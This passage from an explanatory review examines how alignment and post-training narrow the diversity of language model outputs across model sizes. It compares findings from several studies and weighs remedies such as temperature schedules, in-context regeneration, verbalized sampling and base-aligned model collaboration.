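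A quality-adjusted score can rise with model size even when originality does not. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored each text by the harmonic mean of its quality and the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data. Between OLMo 1B and 7B, the quality of story endings rose from 0.61 to 0.77, while the share of new five-word runs stayed at about 0.37. On problems that call for using everyday objects in unusual ways, quality rose from 0.28 to 0.46 and the share of new runs from 0.51 to 0.52. In poetry, new phrasing increased but quality did not. The study drew one text per prompt, so its scores measure novelty relative to the training data, not variety between repeated answers.

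### What alignment changed at each size

Shypula and colleagues' average story scores allow a rough comparison of alignment's effect in small and large models, which their test of small against large models does not provide. The table gives effective diversity on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the three templates.

| Version | 7B or 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Meta aligned | 3.4 | 5.4 |
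| Tülu 2 SFT | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Meta aligned | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Tülu 3 full | 18.8 | 18.1 |

The full Tülu 3 recipe doubled the 8B model's effective diversity but raised the 70B model's by only 18 per cent. The aligned 70B model scored slightly lower than the aligned 8B model, although its base model had scored far higher. When the prompt contained only the request, without examples, alignment raised the 8B model's score from 9.9 to 19.0 and lowered the 70B model's from 18.0 to 16.0.

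One would expect this pattern if much of the benefit of alignment comes from removing bad stories. In response to the bare request, the 8B base model's stories were much worse than the 70B base model's, but after the full Tülu 3 recipe both sizes averaged above 90 out of 100 for quality. The 8B model had more room to improve in quality, while both models lost about 65 per cent of their raw diversity.

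Tülu 2 fits this pattern less well. DPO raised its effective diversity by 8.7 points at 7B and 9.6 points at 70B, though the relative gain was still larger in the 7B model.

Meta's aligned models had lower effective diversity than their base models at both sizes, contrary to the general conclusion that post-training raises it. Meta's aligned Llama 3.1 lost 58 per cent at 8B and 51 per cent at 70B. The judge's quality ratings explain much of the difference between recipes. For the bare request at 8B, the judge gave Meta's version 37 and Tülu 3's 91, a surprisingly wide gap for two assistants built on the same base model. Differences in how the models responded to the prompt format might have contributed.

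### How the score handles quality

The story formula multiplies the quality of both stories, so doubling every story's quality from 0.45 to 0.90 quadruples the score, even if the stories are as similar as before. If raw diversity fell from 0.6 to 0.2 at the same time, the score would still rise from 0.12 to 0.16. Someone who needs a single publishable story might accept that, but a writer looking for rough ideas might not.

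In a smaller experiment, Shypula and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, counting a pair only if quality and difference both exceeded 0.5. They used ten prompts each for creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming. In creative writing, larger models scored higher under both the multiplied score (effect size 0.47) and the threshold (0.41). They also scored higher under both in argumentative writing (0.54 and 0.37).

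In brainstorming, the effects were −0.34 and −0.23, neither significant. The judge rated larger models' suggestions no better than smaller models', and their raw diversity was clearly lower (−0.48). The advantage of larger models may therefore disappear on tasks where small models already write acceptable answers.

The quality bar for programs is low because the tasks have no goal. A function that adds 1 to its input is as valid as one that solves an interesting problem, and a function that adds 2 counts as a new behaviour. The comparison also includes the type of the result, so a program that returns 3 differs from one that returns 3.0. To limit such trivial differences, the researchers repeated the experiment with every program required to return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers. Larger models again had higher effective diversity, with an effect size of 0.35.

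A more serious fault appears in a second formula for programs, which averages over pairs. As written, it gives a pair a distance of 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and behave alike, and 1 in every other case. A valid program and a broken one therefore count as different. Three hypothetical sets of 32 programs show the effect:

| Set of 32 programs | Pairwise score as written | Score if a pair with any invalid program gets 0 |
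|---|---|---|
| 16 identical in behaviour, 16 broken | 0.52 | 0 |
| 32 identical in behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| 16 with one behaviour, 16 with another | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In the first set, 256 (16 × 16) of the 496 pairs combine a working program with a broken one, which gives a score of 0.52. Repairing the broken programs so that they behave like the working ones would lower the score to zero. The formula therefore gives credit for invalid output, which the measure was supposed to prevent.

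The fault may not affect the published results. Shypula and colleagues explain that the simple count is enough for most of their experiments, and that they need the pairwise formula when they compare only valid programs, a set that contains no mixed pairs. They also state the rule differently in their appendix on writing, where a pair scores 0 if either output is invalid.

### Unique programs per parameter

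Shypula and colleagues also divided effective diversity by each model's parameter count, adding Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models to cover more sizes. Small models, down to about 500 million parameters, were consistently the most efficient by this measure.

Parameter efficiency matters for cost, since someone generating a large set of synthetic programs may prefer many attempts from a cheap model to a few from an expensive one. It does not indicate whether the cheap model's output is more varied than the expensive one's, or whether the cheap model lost less variety in alignment.

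Dividing by parameter count also favours small models almost automatically. A 70B model that wrote 32 valid and different programs for every prompt would have the highest possible score of 1, or 0.014 per billion parameters. A 0.5B model would match that efficiency with a score of 0.007, which is about one valid program for every four prompts.

A fairer test would give both models the same amount of compute. If the compute needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a 0.5B model could write about 4,500 programs with the compute a 70B model uses to write 32. But if the small model can produce only 20 behaviours for a given task, writing more programs will not take it past 20. Shypula and colleagues tested only 32 samples per prompt and call for further work on whether some models run out of new programs sooner.

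### One long answer in place of several short ones

All of these measures compare separate answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that such comparisons overstate what alignment removes, because one long answer from an aligned model can contain the useful points of many of the base model's answers.

The researchers compared Llama 2 7B with its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, drawing five answers to each question. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice. On the disputed topics, the average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the aligned one, and the average answer became eleven times as long. On the open-ended questions, overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.34 and length almost quadrupled.

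To see what the aligned model had left out, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer's information an aligned answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with new information tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what was in the aligned answer. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured coverage as the number of words two answers share divided by the number of different words across both. This measure understates coverage of short base answers. A base answer of 100 different words scores only 0.33 against an aligned answer that contains all of them among 300 different words. GPT-4's ratings avoid this problem.

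On the disputed questions, most of the base model's answers took one side, while the aligned model usually presented both sides in all five samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the aligned answers are longer. On a disputed topic, an aligned answer was about as long as eleven base answers, so one would expect it to cover what any one of them said. A stricter test would count the useful points in one aligned answer and in eleven base answers combined. The base answers might contain more, even if each added little alone.

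For questions of information or advice, the argument addresses much of the complaint about repeated sampling. If the first answer gives every useful consideration, the user loses nothing when the second answer repeats them. But the evidence covers only the useful points that the base model produced in five attempts, so it does not show that the aligned answer was complete.

The argument does not apply to requests where each answer has to be a single thing. A longer story does not contain the other stories a model might have written, and a program that does one job cannot replace ten that do different jobs. Lake and colleagues excluded most questions about coding, document writing and summarizing. Even on matters of opinion, a model that always presents both sides is no use to a researcher who wants simulated survey respondents to answer yes or no in realistic proportions.

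Lake and colleagues used only the 7B size of Llama 2, so they could not test whether larger aligned models fit more into an answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, come closer to that question. They prompted 18 models from four families, between 0.6B and 72B parameters, to list as many valid answers as possible, and scored 50 answers per question by diversity coverage:

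$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{a\in U}q(a)}{B\,q_{\max}}$$

Here $U$ is the set of distinct answers, $q(a)$ is the quality of answer $a$, $B$ is the number of answers, and $q_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality. Unlike NoveltyBench's utility score, coverage does not depend on the order of the answers.

The largest models did not have the highest average coverage. Qwen3 14B ranked first on NoveltyBench's own prompts, at 47.0 per cent, and OLMo 2 1B ranked first on the WildChat prompts, at 23.8 per cent. On the WildChat test set, OLMo 2 1B averaged 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0. Choosing a model at random for each prompt gave 27.8 distinct answers, with an average quality of 3.7.

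The 1B model wins because the score adds up quality across answers instead of requiring a minimum. Forty distinct answers of quality 3 total 120, while fifteen of quality 7 total 105. If only answers of quality 5 or higher counted, the first set would score 0 and the second 15. A user who can quickly skim a long list for one good idea might prefer the forty answers, but the fifteen are better for automatic use without any checking.

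## Whether prompting and decoding recover the lost variety

An aligned model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to produce others. Suppose it gives three answers with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Three separate samples contain about 1.5 different answers on average. If a user asks for three different answers in one reply, the model can list all three, although its probabilities have not changed. If a thousand users each ask for one answer, about 800 will still get the same one.

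A new prompt or sampling method can therefore bring single answers back towards the base model's distribution, or produce a varied list on request. If large aligned models regained more of the base distribution than small ones, part of their extra loss of diversity would come from the usual way of querying them. If they only wrote better lists, the alternatives would still exist in their weights, but the loss under repeated sampling would remain.

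Some uses need a model's answers to vary from one attempt to the next. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on sampling diversity unrelated to the PRISM questions on values, points out that reinforcement learning stalls when a model's repeated attempts are all variants of one solution.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. If tuning only raised each whole answer's probability to a power, as the theory of typicality bias describes for equally good answers, a matching temperature applied to whole answers would undo it exactly. But sampling programs apply temperature to one token at a time, which introduces errors along with new ideas.

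Suppose an early word decides the subject of a story, and the model gives three subjects probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At each of the next 100 positions, one suitable token has a probability of 0.999, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally.

| Temperature | Stories on the commonest subject | Stories with at least one unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 10% |
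| 1.2 | 74% | 63% |
| 1.4 | 69% | 99% |

Errors accumulate over the whole story, while the subject depends on a single choice. When the most common subject's share has fallen by 11 points, almost every story contains a mistake.

In the models that Springer and colleagues fine-tuned with ordinary SFT, raising the temperature lowered the judged quality of stories, and beyond a point it stopped increasing diversity. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* reports that on school mathematics, raising an aligned model's temperature reduced accuracy without adding meaningful variety. On open-ended prompts, high temperatures produced long, poor answers that scored well on lexical diversity.

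A program can also change the temperature during generation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a schedule that starts with a high temperature and lowers it, for example from 1.2 to 0.1. In a test on exam questions with a reasoning model, majority voting worked better when attempts branched off early in the answer than when they branched off late. In the example above, using a high temperature only at the start would avoid most of the errors, but at 1.2 the most common subject would still account for 74 per cent of the stories.

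These experiments do not show how much variety a higher temperature recovers at different model sizes. A large model might still write usable text at a higher temperature if it gives unsuitable tokens less probability, but it might also need a higher temperature to vary its subjects if it concentrates more probability on a few of them.

### Rewording the request and asking again

Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of getting eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, using the 100 prompts they had written for NoveltyBench:

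- Resampling sends the same prompt eight times at temperature 1.
- Paraphrasing words the prompt differently each time.
- The system prompt method adds a standing instruction, placed before the user's message, to give every user a novel answer.
- In-context regeneration asks for a different answer each time and keeps all the earlier answers in the conversation.

Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. The paraphrasing result suggests that the models' preferred answers do not depend on the exact wording of a request. The system prompt gives every sample the same instruction and no record of the other samples, so the model can produce the same "novel" answer every time.

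In-context regeneration brought all three models roughly level with the eight people who had answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also scored higher than the people on utility. But the comparison favours the models, because they had to avoid repeating their own earlier answers, while the people didn't have to avoid repeating one another's. For instance, two people named Maryam Mirzakhani as a winner of the Fields Medal, and two rolled a 20 on an imaginary die.

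The result shows that these models can produce about as many alternatives as a small group of people, but not that their single answers became more varied, since the first answer in each conversation is an ordinary sample. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that users have to elicit this diversity deliberately. They did not test smaller versions of the three models, so the experiment cannot show whether regeneration works better at larger sizes.

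### Planning first and writing several stories at once

Springer and colleagues tested two such methods on the aligned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, at four sizes per family. They used the same opening, "Once upon a time", and the same entropy score as in their comparison of base and aligned models.

In the first method, brainstorming, the model writes ideas for a story and then writes a story that follows them. In the second, the model is told to make the stories different and writes 2, 8 or 32 of them in one reply. The researchers repeated each procedure many times and pooled all the stories before calculating entropy.

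With brainstorming, larger aligned models still wrote less varied stories than smaller ones in both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. When the models wrote several stories at once, diversity still fell with size in Qwen2.5, but entropy stayed roughly constant across sizes in Llama 3. This method raised diversity the most, but every method left the aligned models much less diverse than their base models.

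The Llama base models became more varied with size, so the gap between them and the aligned models widens from 1B to 70B even when the aligned models' score stays constant.

Brainstorming may help less because the aligned model also generates the ideas. If SFT has narrowed the range of subjects, writing a plan first does not widen it. Annotation-anchored training has the same two steps, but it protects the range of subjects during SFT.

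Pooling also favoured the method with several stories per reply. If a model wrote the same 32 different stories in every reply, its pooled entropy would be high even though each new reply added nothing. A gap remained despite this advantage, so single-answer prompts are less likely to explain the whole loss. Springer and colleagues do not report how the extra variety affected the quality of these models' stories.

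### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of narrowing, designed a prompt to get around it. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. The standard procedure for creative writing has three steps:

1. The prompt asks for five answers with their probabilities. It can also ask for unusual ones, for example answers with a probability below 0.10.
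2. The model writes the answers and the numbers as ordinary text. The numbers are its own estimates, and the program does not calculate them from the network's scores.
3. The researchers repeat the request six times to collect 30 answers.

Their explanation is that tuning favours the most typical response to whatever the user requests. A user who asks for one joke therefore gets the most typical joke. They argue that when the user asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a set that resembles the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

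One check compared the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down for the names of US states with the names' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from those frequencies. RedPajama only approximates Claude's training data, though, and a model may be able to describe a distribution without sampling from it.

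Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting, measured by embedding distance. People also found its answers more varied. The table shows their average ratings for pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct prompt | Plain list of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
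| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The benefit of asking for probabilities depends on the task. For jokes, asking for a list accounted for 93 per cent of the gain, and the probabilities added little. For stories, asking for a list alone had almost no effect.

The extra variety was also useful for training other models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 mathematics problems, which the researchers used to fine-tune smaller models. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8 per cent before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6 per cent with the repetitive problems from direct prompts, but rose to 34.3 per cent with problems from plain lists and 36.1 per cent with problems from verbalized sampling.

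### Lists and distributions

A model can produce pooled lists with high diversity without having regained its base distribution. Suppose a model returns the same five unrelated poems in each of six lists. The 30 poems form 435 pairs, of which 75 match. The average distance is therefore 83 per cent of the maximum, although the lists after the first add nothing new. A model that writes one poem at a time and always writes the same one scores zero.

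A program can turn a list into varied single answers by showing only one item, chosen at random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this when they simulated people responding to a request for a charity donation. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies, and the program chose one, either with equal chances or according to the probabilities the model stated. The simulated donations were closer to those of real people than the donations simulated with direct prompting. Users see more varied answers this way, but part of the randomness comes from the program.

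The best evidence that tuning leaves some variety intact comes from Tülu 3 70B. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of its poems after each stage of post-training, on a scale from 0 to 100. The base model scored 45.4. With direct prompts, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 throughout, so prompting could still recover most of the variety that DPO removed from direct answers.

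After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8 per cent for direct prompting. This closed 56 per cent of the gap between the aligned and base models. The remaining gap was already present after SFT. Some of it may come from poor text produced by the base model, and some may be variety that the prompt could not recover. The test covers only the 70B model, so it does not show whether an 8B model would recover a larger or smaller share.

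### Whether more capable models gain more

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that larger models benefit more from verbalized sampling. They compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash on creative writing. The gain in diversity over direct prompting was 1.5 to 2 times as large in the larger models. Plain lists and standard verbalized sampling lowered answer quality, but less so in the larger models. Two variants of verbalized sampling, one with step-by-step reasoning and one spread over several turns, improved the larger models' answer quality. They kept the claim in the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and described the larger models there as "more capable".

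A larger gain does not necessarily mean more diversity in the end. In the following hypothetical case, the large model gains twice as much and is still the less varied of the two:

| | Direct prompt | Verbalized sampling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 18 | 23 | 5 |
| Large model | 11 | 21 | 10 |

If large models start lower because ordinary sampling shows less of their variety, they have more to recover. Testing the effect of size would require comparing the final scores with the base models' scores at each size, which is impossible for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 because their developers have not released the base models. The comparison also covers only two pairs, and the models in each pair may differ in training as well as size.

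Liu and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested the method on simple questions with many correct answers. They compared asking the model for all the answers with asking for all the answers and their probabilities. The table shows percentage coverage after 50 answers.

| Where the instruction stood | Llama 8B: plain to verbalized | GPT-4o: plain to verbalized |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 88.6 to 89.8 | 89.8 to 84.3 |
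| System prompt | 72.0 to 79.2 | 68.1 to 68.6 |

Asking for probabilities in the system prompt helped Llama 8B more than GPT-4o. Asking for them in the user's prompt helped Llama 8B but made GPT-4o worse. For both models, verbalized sampling as first published, which puts the instruction in the system prompt, covered fewer answers than Liu and colleagues' plain request in the user's prompt.

Liu and colleagues' questions call for short facts, so a model can score well by continuing a list. The human ratings suggest that the stated probabilities matter more in creative writing. The two models also come from different families. Liu and colleagues' result shows that the advantage of more capable models does not extend to every kind of list, but it does not refute the claim about creative writing.

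Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 40 questions of the same kind and found that verbalized sampling covered more correct answers than asking for a plain list. Almost all answers were correct with every method. The researchers asked for 20 answers at a time instead of as many as possible, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Combining a base model with its aligned version

Base-aligned model collaboration, or BACo, takes the missing variety from the base model itself. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave about three times as many distinct answers as the aligned version, but much worse ones. BACo uses both models to write a single answer, one token at a time:

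1. Both models read the prompt and the text so far, and each calculates probabilities for the next token.
2. If the aligned model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model supplies the token.
3. Otherwise the program checks the base model's most likely token. If its probability is below a chosen threshold, many continuations are plausible, and the base model supplies the token. If not, the aligned model does.
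4. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the steps, switching models only between words.

With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality* varies this threshold, plots diversity against quality and measures the area under the curve. Averaged over three open-ended tasks and several semantic measures, the area was 0.360 for BACo and 0.104 for the aligned model sampled at different temperatures. The best competing method, in which the aligned model adds occasional tokens to the base model's text, scored 0.247.

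Including the base model matters more than the rule for switching. On NoveltyBench, switching at random gave an area of 0.409, compared with 0.452 for the best rule. Switching between two aligned models gave only 0.006.

Four annotators judged BACo's sets of answers more diverse in 79 per cent of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64 per cent on WildChat, but their agreement about diversity was low (Fleiss' kappa 0.27). They also rated its answers higher for quality, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench.

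In a test at 70B, the researchers set BACo's threshold to match the average quality of min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. With BACo, 15 per cent of pairs of answers had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8 per cent for min-p and 5 per cent for top-p. The 8B tests used other measures, so these figures cannot show whether BACo recovers more variety at 70B than at 8B.

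Unlike a request for a list, BACo changes the distribution of single answers. The base model supplies the unusual choices, so BACo's success is not evidence that the aligned model kept its variety. If larger base models are more varied, as Springer and colleagues found for stories, BACo could produce more variety at larger sizes even if the larger aligned models had themselves lost more of it.
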